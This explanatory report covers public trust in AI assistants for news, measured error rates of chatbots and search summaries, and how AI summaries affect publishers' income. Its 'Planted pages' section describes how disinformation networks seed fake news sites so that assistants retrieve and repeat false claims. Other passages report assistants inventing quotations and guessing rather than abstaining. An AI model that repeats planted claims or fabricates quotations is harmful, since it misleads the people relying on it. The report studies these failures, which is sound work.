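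The two findings are compatible if people need to trust an assistant before they will use it but don't think of trust as a reason for using it. Few passengers say they picked an airline because it was safe, but passengers would stop flying with one they thought dangerous. People might similarly need an assistant to seem reliable enough, then decide whether to use it based on speed. The correlation could also arise because people come to trust assistants after using them and noticing few mistakes.

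Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher tested people's understanding of AI with true-or-false questions. People who scored higher were also more aware of AI tools. But among people with similar awareness of these tools, those who understood AI better used and trusted it slightly less, mainly because they knew about its limitations.

### When a slower source is worth the time

A simple calculation shows why someone might sensibly use the less accurate of two sources. Suppose an assistant takes one minute to answer and is wrong 10% of the time, while a search through newspapers takes six minutes and gives a wrong answer 4% of the time. These numbers are invented. Let L be the time, in minutes, that someone would lose by acting on a wrong answer. The expected cost of each source is the time it takes plus the chance of an error multiplied by L:

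- Assistant: 1 + 0.10L
- Newspaper search: 6 + 0.04L

The search costs less when 6 + 0.04L < 1 + 0.10L, which means L must be more than 5/0.06, or about 83 minutes.

| A wrong answer leads to | Time lost (L) | Expected cost, assistant | Expected cost, newspaper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trip to a closed museum | 20 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| A missed train | 60 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
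| A day lost to a visa mistake | 480 minutes | 49.0 minutes | 25.2 minutes |

In general, the slower source is worth using when a mistake would waste more time than a threshold, which is the extra time that source takes divided by the difference between the two error rates. Because only the difference matters, a person who becomes equally suspicious of both sources has no reason to switch. If checking a newspaper takes five minutes longer, someone who thinks assistants are wrong 20% of the time and newspapers 14% still has a threshold of 83 minutes. Even someone who distrusts assistants, thinking they are wrong 30% of the time and newspapers only 4%, should use the assistant for small things, where a mistake would waste less than about 19 minutes.

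People choose sources by the error rates they believe, which may be wrong. A user who thinks the assistant's error rate is 5% instead of 10% will switch to newspapers only when a mistake would waste more than 500 minutes. That user would ask the assistant about the visa and lose about 24 minutes more on average than by searching. Experience will do little to correct such beliefs when users can't judge the quality of the information even afterwards.

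Better assistants would raise the threshold too. If their error rate fell from 10% to 6%, a newspaper search would be worthwhile only for mistakes that would waste more than 250 minutes. But an assistant can also make it quicker to check a human source. Suppose it still has a 10% error rate but finds the right article, which takes the user only three more minutes to read. If the article is still wrong 4% of the time, checking becomes worthwhile for mistakes that would waste more than 50 minutes, instead of 83. Whether assistants lead people to consult newspapers less or more therefore depends partly on how easily users can get from the answer to the source.

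People use AI assistants less for news than for other information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults had used chatbots for that purpose. The calculation predicts that people will care least about the extra accuracy when they want political news. A voter who misunderstands a trade bill usually loses no time, so L is close to zero and the calculation always favors the quicker source, even if millions of such mistakes could change an election. But it assumes that people begin with a question, and most news reaches them before they have thought to ask one. Many also follow the news out of habit or for company, and an assistant's speed doesn't help much with either.

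### Where people say they check a doubtful story

Choosing where to check a suspicious story is closer to the situation in the calculation, since the person already has a question. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 Digital News Report, 38% of people surveyed said they would check with a news source they trusted, 14% with social media and 9% with an AI chatbot, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. Official sources (such as government websites) and search engines were the next most common choices after trusted news.

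The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* found that 43% would rely on news publishers, counting those who would look for them through search engines or social media. Another 13% didn't know what they would do, rising to 29% among people who couldn't place themselves politically. People with little formal education were less likely to name news outlets, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. Adults under 35 named news outlets about as often as older people, but were much more likely to also name chatbots, social media and other users' comments.

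The 2026 report did not repeat the comparison in its chapter on chatbots, but it did cover how people who use chatbots for news use them. Of these users, 33% had asked a chatbot to assess the reliability of a news source, or roughly 3% of all adults. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is limited, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there may want an assessment from outside the local press. Publishers elsewhere would also have trouble assessing their own reliability, since they have an interest in the result.

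Search engines are still a common way to check news stories. Reed (2026) reports in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten American adults got news from search at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or find out whether it was true. But a search now often returns an AI summary above the links. Eddy (2026) found in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults said they saw these summaries at least sometimes. People who say they would "search for it" may therefore read an AI summary, so the 9% who named chatbots in 2025 probably understates how many people now check stories with AI.

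### Whether a respected name makes an answer more believable

How much people trust an assistant's answer may depend partly on the outlets it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people in the UK by Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body for digital publishers. When people completely trusted the cited source, trust in the AI answer was above 90%. It was around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

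If the names themselves caused those differences, an assistant would lose most of its users' confidence by citing a little-known website instead of a respected newspaper. That would be strong evidence that people still trust human sources, and trust assistants because of the sources they cite.

But the survey found a correlation, which could have other explanations. People who trust almost everything would rate both the newspaper and the answer highly. People also tend to trust outlets that share their views, so an answer citing such an outlet may match what they already believed. Swapping the cited names at random would separate their effect from both of these. The AOP also represents publishers who want AI companies to pay for their work, and this result helps their case. The gap between 90% and 25% is so large that the names probably matter somewhat, but the survey can't show how much.

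### Why surveys cannot show that trust has moved

High trust among AI users may mean only that people who distrust AI don't use it. If 18% of adults ask AI factual questions and 75% of them trust the answers, then only about 14% of all adults both ask and trust. The share of users who trust AI can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 people use an assistant and 16 of them trust it. If 20 more people start using it and 10 of those already trusted it, trust among users falls from 80% to 65%.

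People also describe their own behaviour inaccurately. The Reuters Institute warns that many may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check the news, partly because checking sounds responsible. Survey answers about AI also depend on whether people notice it. The share of Americans who said they often saw AI summaries in search results rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Eddy points out that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both.

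Surveys of deliberate use understate how much AI-written information people take in, because someone who sees AI summaries in search results every day may truthfully say they never use a chatbot for news. But surveys of exposure overstate how many people have chosen to depend on AI, since a person may read a summary only because it appeared at the top of the page. They may believe it or scroll past it to a newspaper they like, so reading it shows very little about whom they trust.

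Researchers usually survey different people each year, so even perfectly accurate answers would not show how each person's trust changed. Suppose 40 people in 100 trust newspapers one year and 37 the next, while the number who trust assistants rises from 20 to 23. Three people may have switched their trust from newspapers to assistants. Or three may have lost trust in newspapers without gaining trust in assistants, while three others who still trust newspapers began to trust assistants too. Both cases produce the same totals, but only the first is a shift from human sources to AI.

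The closest thing to direct evidence is that people who use AI for information say they have cut back on news and even more on search engines. This suggests that people now use assistants to find some of the information they used to get elsewhere, especially from search engines. But people are guessing about their past habits, and using a newspaper less doesn't mean trusting it less.

Researchers could better measure how far people use and trust AI assistants by following the same people for several years and recording what they read as well as what they say. They could also ask them questions on which a newspaper and an assistant disagree, pay them for correct answers, and see which source they act on.

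## How an assistant produces an answer, and how often it is wrong

People mostly use AI assistants because they are quick, and whether that is sensible depends on how often the answers are wrong. In late May 2025, journalists at public broadcasters in Finland and the Netherlands asked several assistants who the Pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died more than a month earlier. The three answers appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Together, the answers illustrate several ways an assistant can go wrong.

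### From the question to the answer

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers when it predicts badly. It learns patterns rather than a list of facts with dates and sources. In text from before April 2025, "Francis" nearly always followed the words "the current pope is", so a model trained on that text will keep naming him unless newer information overrides it. Models make a different kind of error with facts that appear on only a few pages. A model may have learned what a case number or a minor official's surname looks like without learning the right one, and can produce a convincing but wrong answer.

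Most assistants can search the web to make up for this. The model, or a rule set by the company, determines whether a question triggers a search, and one that looks easy may not. Gemini's answer about the Pope had no links and referred the user to the Dutch broadcaster's websites, so it probably came from training alone.

When an assistant searches, software turns the question into one or more queries, takes pages from a search index, picks out passages and gives them to the model along with the question. These pages may be old or unsuitable. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment.

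The model then writes the answer a word or so at a time, drawing on both the passages and its training. When the two disagree, often no separate step checks which is right. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Pages can also conflict, especially during a developing story. All four assistants had trouble reporting the number of deaths in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that they often combined articles from different dates.

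Some details in an assistant's answer do not come from any web page. When asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity altered one quotation and gave two others that appear to be invented. Of the 1,053 answers in the study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations.

Some systems write citations as part of the answer, and others match sentences to pages afterwards. Either way, the linked page may not support the sentence. For example, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article on Yle for a claim about Francis that the article does not contain.

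These assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Google builds AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from pages it retrieves, and says this makes them less prone to invention than other AI systems. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested this by running 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages cited. About 11% lacked support:

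- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. One overview listed AXS as a seller of Coachella festival tickets, but none of its sources mentioned AXS.
- Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

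The true figure may be lower, because the researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could save the pages. An unsupported claim can still be true; AXS, for example, may well sell the tickets.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of health questions, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support. They put 3,611 questions to Google in mid-September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Among overviews on the riskiest questions, 17.6% had no citations, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

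Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for about 95% of health claims. These came from only 74 overviews on trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used long, realistic questions from a medical benchmark, with a median length of 31 words. Xu and colleagues also accepted loose support from any page the overview cited, but Agnoli and colleagues checked statements against their own citations. Their software tended to miss support that human readers could see, although the 56.7% includes a correction for this.

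Agnoli and colleagues also used a language model to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. So a reader who opens a link and finds nothing relevant learns that the citation is bad, but not that the claim is false. If the cited page does support the claim, the reader still has to judge whether the page is right.

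### Guessing and abstaining

A model that does not know an answer can guess or admit it. The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and no answer scores 0. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − c(1−p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

p > c/(1+c).

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. For a drug dose, where a wrong answer might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%. OpenAI researchers quoted in the broadcasters' report argue that training and testing mostly apply no penalty for wrong answers, and that models therefore learn to guess.

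Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. The rates varied widely in October and November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers the round of tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%.

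A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out everything the model got right. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives approximate results for three models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
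| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of the three and also the most wrong ones. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong about 24% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. By the scoring rule above, Fable does better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. Someone checking a tax rule should therefore prefer Carbon, though Fable might be preferable for settling a pub argument. The questions are hard, though, and an assistant that can look things up should do better on many of them.

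The rate can also change quickly. It fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The rate for the later GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but on a revised version of the test without the easiest questions, so the increase may not mean that the newer model guesses more.

Web search can lead an assistant to answer more questions without making its answers more reliable. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, describes how ten chatbots responded to false claims in the news.

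| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Neither (mostly debunked the claim) | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to chatbots being more willing to answer. This explains much of the rise, but the share of answers that were false also grew, from about 26% to 35%. If chatbots did equally well in both years on the questions they would have answered in 2024, they got more than half of the others wrong. That would mean they had tended to decline the questions they were more likely to get wrong. But NewsGuard used different claims each year, and the newer ones may have been harder.

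Products also varied widely around the average. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Inflection's chatbot 57%, according to the technology site The Decoder. Perplexity had debunked every false claim a year earlier but now repeated almost half.

A chatbot may decline to answer because its makers want it to avoid a subject, not because it is being cautious. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Users cannot easily tell whether a chatbot lacks the answer or its makers do not want it to give one.

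### Answers about the news

The broadcasters' study is still one of the largest tests of how assistants handle news. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, with serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

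Gemini raised the overall figure, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. On accuracy alone, all four fell between 18% and 22%. Sourcing aside, the subject of the question mattered more than the product. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

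The study has several weaknesses as a guide to ordinary use. The journalists told the assistants to use their own organisation's material where possible, which a normal user would not do. They worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their content. They also did not rate any human-written articles by the same standard.

These results are from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on that scale since. The EBU and BBC found that assistants had improved before then. In tests by the BBC alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, even though the first round used paid versions of most of the assistants. Major accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%.

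A more recent study suggests that political questions remain difficult for AI assistants. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, though the last two are much more a matter of opinion than accuracy is.

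### Planted pages

Because assistants draw on the web, someone can try to get them to repeat a false claim by publishing it online, usually on many sites that look like independent news outlets. Generated content makes it cheap to fill these sites. A search index may then return several of their pages for the same question, and the model may treat them as separate sources that agree. The method works best on questions that reputable sites have not covered, because the search has little else to return. It also works best before journalists have had time to investigate.

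In an early case reported by Axios, John Mark Dougan's Russian disinformation network used AI to write for its 167 websites, which had names such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". NewsGuard tested chatbots on 19 false stories from the network. In 570 responses, the chatbots repeated the story outright 152 times, repeated it with a disclaimer 29 times, debunked it 245 times and refused to answer 144 times.

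Assistants also use state media, which are easier to identify than disguised sites. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited Russian state-linked sources, including outlets under European Union sanctions. An answer may cite such an outlet only to report what the Russian government claims, so this figure does not measure how often the chatbots repeated falsehoods.

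Other researchers think the danger from planted pages has been overstated. In 2025, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots on claims linked to Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites that some researchers suspected of targeting AI models. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% cited the network, usually with a warning. The team attributed these cases to a lack of reliable coverage and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models. Their study was small, and the two explanations overlap, because a planted page does most harm where there is little reliable coverage.

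In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 30 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The results appear in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI and edited by a journalist. Some questions assumed the falsehood was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the claim in about three-quarters of their 180 answers and failed to challenge it in 12, or 7%. In one error, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, when it came from a video impersonating the magazine.

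In NewsGuard's own audit seven months earlier, in January 2026, the result was much worse, with 11 leading chatbots repeating false claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). Assistants may have improved since then, but the choice of claims could also explain the gap. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that its audits test claims in the month they are spreading, while some of the narratives in the NPR test were months old. By then journalists and fact-checkers had often published corrections that the assistants could find.

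### Why the error rates differ so much

The main results range from 7% to 59%, but they count different things.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | A news answer with at least one significant problem | 45% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | A claim that the cited pages do not support | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | A health statement that its citations do not support | 43% of cited statements |
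| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | An answer that leaves a false narrative unchallenged | 7% of answers |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | A wrong answer to a question the model did not get right | 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra |

Error rates are usually higher when a study counts answers containing any error than when it counts individual claims. The overviews studied by Xu and colleagues contained about 13 claims each. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only 22% of overviews would have been fully supported. The actual share was 42% because unsupported claims clustered in some overviews, but most overviews still contained at least one.

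How refusals are counted can matter just as much. In June 2025 NewsGuard (2025) collected 330 chatbot answers, of which 94 contained false information, 38 were non-responses and 198 were debunks. NewsGuard counted non-responses as failures, which gave a failure rate of 40%. Counting only false answers gives 28%. Artificial Analysis' formula, which divides false answers by all answers that were not right, would give 71% (94 of 132).

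The tests also cover different products. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact points out that an outside tester often cannot tell which version people are using. Results can also vary with the user's language, location and subscription. A model that guesses too readily without web access may do well in an assistant that searches first, and a good model may do badly if the search returns poor pages.

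### Compared with what people would otherwise have read

To tell whether an assistant leaves its users better or worse informed, its error rate has to be compared with that of whatever they would have used instead. Of the five tests in the table, only the one by NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison for the answers themselves. The researchers put the same 30 questions to four search engines, and in 18 of 120 cases (15%), the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The standard was lenient, since one accurate link among several false ones was enough to pass, but the chatbots still failed less than half as often as the search engines. The difference is uncertain because the test used only 30 questions, and Google objected that such questions are rare.

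AI summaries in search results did worse than the ordinary links beneath them. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and answered most of them correctly, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those.

The credibility of search results also depends on how far down the page a person reads. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page, about half of which went to social media and video platforms. But the first three links scored slightly higher than the overview's sources. The health study's results partly match this, since pages cited in overviews did worse than the top five links on four of six quality criteria. That study did not grade the links against the physicians' criteria, so it cannot show whether reading them would have given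 someone a better answer.

Newspapers make mistakes as well. In a survey by the journalism researcher Scott Maier, published in 2005, people who had been sources for articles in 14 American newspapers reported errors in 61% of the articles. Many of these errors were small or matters of judgement, so the closest comparison is with the 81% of assistants' answers in which the broadcasters found any problem, not the 20% that had major accuracy problems. The two studies used different judges and standards, but they suggest that the gap between assistants and newspapers may be smaller than the broadcasters' figures imply.

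An assistant can reduce errors overall while making some people worse informed. As an invented example, suppose without assistants half the people with a question would read a newspaper and be wrong 4% of the time. Another 30% would rely on a social media post and be wrong 30% of the time, and the remaining 20% would guess and be wrong half the time. Together they would be wrong 21% of the time. If they all switched to an assistant with a 10% error rate, errors would fall by about half, but the newspaper readers would be wrong two and a half times as often.

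People who use chatbots for news may be more like those newspaper readers than the others, since chatbot use is more common among people who already get plenty of news elsewhere. Whether chatbots leave them less informed depends on whether they still read the newspaper.

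## How assistants depend on human reporting and fact-checking

Someone who gives up newspapers for an AI assistant still depends on them, because much of what an assistant can find out about recent events comes from reporters and fact-checkers. Good reporting therefore makes assistants more useful. But assistants also compete with news sites for readers, and the sites need those readers' visits to pay for the reporting.

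### What a fact-check does to an assistant's answer

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* (Wack et al., 2026) tested four leading models on 63 false stories from eight known influence operations. The models rejected the story in 81% of 2,268 responses and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true.

The models did better on stories that a fact-checking organisation certified by the International Fact-Checking Network had already debunked. They rejected those 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

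The study does not show that fact-checks caused the whole difference, because fact-checkers don't choose stories at random. They tend to pick stories that are spreading widely, and reporters often cover the same ones, so the models may have learned from the news coverage instead. The sample is also smaller than the 2,268 responses suggest, because they cover only 63 stories. The overall rate of 81% implies that about 18 of those stories had a fact-check, so the study compares roughly 18 stories with 45.

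Wack and colleagues found that models echoed the wording of corrections published in time for their training. This is better evidence that the fact-checks themselves mattered, though the researchers call the analysis exploratory. In a proper test, fact-checkers would pair similar false stories and randomly choose which of each pair to check first.

From February 2026, reporters at the British charity Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and asked again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. After Full Fact published its article on a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window, every model that had called the picture real corrected its answer. Grok cited Full Fact when it corrected its answer about a fake image of burning ambulances. One Gemini model also cited Full Fact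 when it corrected its false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. But two Gemini models continued to describe a generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

These corrections came within days, so they must have come from web searches rather than training. An answer that cites the fact-check very probably used it, though other outlets may have debunked some of the claims in the same few days. Full Fact has an interest in showing that its work matters. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks of many of the claims were already online.

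An assistant can also bring a fact-check to people who would never have found it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that chatbots had given him the substance of debunks that existed only in Turkish. If fact-checks accounted for the whole gap between 76% and 93%, one article would lead assistants to clearly reject a false story 170 more times per 1,000 questions about it, but the fact-checker would earn nothing from those answers unless users clicked through to the article.

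### Which publishers assistants cite

Only 9% of the 366,087 citations that Yang (2025) analysed in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* were to news sites. The citations came from about 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025, on a site where users compare AI search tools. The 9% figure understates how much assistants rely on reporting, because encyclopedia articles and blog posts often draw on the news too. A few outlets received a disproportionate share of the news citations. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Perplexity's cited the BBC, and Google's cited the Indian site Indiatimes.

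In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) checked whether AI citations are concentrated among certain outlets only because readers' visits are. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. Four outlets with 25% each score 2,500, while four with 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% score 3,900, or 1.56 times as much. In the typical country, citations in Google's AI Overviews were 1.57 times as concentrated as visits to the same outlets. The ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini.

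Some extra concentration is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few links. The data also came mostly from questions in English, and a snapshot of citations can't show whether readers will follow them. But the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries, so assistants did not simply cite the most popular outlets.

The typical correlation between the assistants' rankings of outlets was 0.65, whereas their shared link to popularity would predict about 0.26. Yang found larger differences between companies, but pooled citations from all countries, while Carragher and Carley compared rankings within each country. A second assistant will therefore often cite different articles but probably favour many of the same publishers.

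Local outlets may get little credit for their reporting. Abu-Fadel mentions research in which Microsoft Copilot often bypassed Australian regional outlets. If a local paper breaks a story and a national one rewrites it, an assistant may cite only the national paper.

Citing better outlets also gains AI companies little approval from users. Yang looked at 1,534 cases in which a user chose between two answers that both cited news, and found no clear link between the quality of the outlets and the user's choice. But in the British publishers' survey, trust in an answer closely followed trust in the source it cited. That survey asked people directly about the source, whereas people comparing two answers may not look at the links.

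### How many readers still reach the source

In 2025, Pew Research Center used Americans' browsing records to publish early figures on how often people click through from Google searches. About 18% of searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives matching results from panel data. The summaries may not have caused the whole gap in clicks, because they tend to appear for simple questions, where people might not have clicked anyway.

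A later experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen avoids that problem. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a browser extension randomly showed or hid the summaries for each participant over two weeks, starting in January 2026. The researchers report in ProMarket that when a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements did not change. People who saw a summary and clicked through stayed no longer on the sites than those who saw no summary, although Google has said that the visits publishers still get are of higher quality.

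A 40% fall in clicks on pages with a summary means a much smaller fall overall. If summaries appear on 18% of searches, and people would otherwise click equally often on all searches, publishers lose about 7% of their clicks from Google. That is close to the median fall of 10% in a mid-2025 survey of premium publishers that Xu and colleagues cite, though publishers were losing visitors for other reasons too. If summaries appeared on 65% of all searches, as they did for questions in Xu and colleagues' tests, the loss would be about 26%.

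AI search summaries affect sites differently. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) contrasts Wikipedia, which lost traffic, with Reddit, where another study found that engagement rose. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the sites the summaries cite most. News publishers have some protection for now, because Google in the UK restricts summaries on breaking news and shows links to articles instead.

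Chatbots send publishers few readers so far. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of people in 27 countries and territories said they always or often clicked through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But these are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share who said they always or often clicked through is about 44% (4 divided by 9).

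The 44% is probably too high, since people tend to overstate how carefully they read, and those who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news. But nothing in the survey suggests that individual chatbot users click less than search users. Chatbot users were also more likely than search or social media users to say that they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. Publishers' income depends on total visits, though, and these will fall if people move from search engines to assistants and click less there.

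### Why free answers can leave nobody to gather the facts

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a paradox about financial markets. An investor might pay for research into a company, hoping to buy its shares before others learn the results. In a perfectly efficient market, the share price would immediately reflect everything anyone knew, so investors who had done no research would benefit as much as those who had paid for it. Nobody would then pay for research, and the price would have no information to reflect (Fortune, 2026).

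An assistant that gives everyone a newspaper's findings for free creates a similar problem. Suppose it costs a newspaper 100 to verify a story, and visits to the article bring in 150. The newspaper publishes it for a profit of 50. If summaries keep 80% of readers away, the visits bring in only 30. The newspaper would lose 70, so it doesn't write the story. The assistant then has nothing to summarise, and even the readers who were content with the summary are worse off.

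These numbers are invented, and 80% is much higher than the measured effect of AI Overviews. The newspaper covers its costs as long as it loses no more than a third of its readers to summaries. If every reader came from a search with a summary, a 40% loss would cut its income to 90, and it would not publish the story. If only half of its readers came from such searches, it would lose 40% of that half, earn 120 and still publish.

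Stories that earn little relative to their cost disappear first. With 80% of readers gone, a celebrity story that costs 5 and used to earn 50 still makes money, but a story that costs 100 breaks even only if it used to earn 500.

Financial markets partly correct themselves, because research becomes more profitable as prices become less informative. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices settle at a point where they reflect only part of the available information. News may lack this correction, because readers usually can't tell that an answer is missing a fact nobody investigated, so they have no reason to go back to the newspaper.

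Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, apply the argument to news. Where publishers produce only true information, the amount of new information I is

I = ((1−λ)V/c)^(1/(ε−σ)).

Here 1−λ is the share of people's searching and reading time that they spend on publishers' own sites, V is how much readers value new information, and c is the cost of producing it. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise with output (ε) and how much more time people spend on news when there is more of it (σ). For example, if ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, the output of news falls by about two-thirds when λ rises from 0 to 0.8 and nothing else changes. If AI also halves the cost of reporting, output falls by a little under half. The cost would have to fall by 80%, the same proportion as the time spent on publishers' sites, to cancel out the loss.

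Cheap falsehoods also change what publishers produce. In the model, if half of readers can tell true stories from false ones and both halves value news equally, publishers produce only true stories as long as a false story costs more than half as much to produce as a true one. AI probably lowers the cost of a false story well below that level.

The model may underestimate how well established newspapers will do, because it leaves out subscriptions and reputation. It fits free websites better, since they depend on advertising and few readers know their names.

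Governments and campaigners can keep publishing without earning anything from visits. Carragher and Carley found that when people asked in a country's national language, 16.7% of assistants' citations of that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. Lost traffic did not cause this pattern, but if independent outlets in other countries stop publishing, assistants could rely more on state-controlled ones there.

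### Who could pay for the reporting

Under licensing deals, AI companies pay publishers to use their articles. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI could bring in more than $250 million over five years. In the worked example, a payment of 70 per story would be enough to get it written. But if one AI company pays for a story, its rivals may be able to summarise another outlet's rewrite for free, so each company would prefer that someone else paid. Deals also tend to favour publishers with large archives and good lawyers. The deals show that AI companies will pay for at least some journalism, but there seems to be no published evidence yet that the money has led to more reporting.

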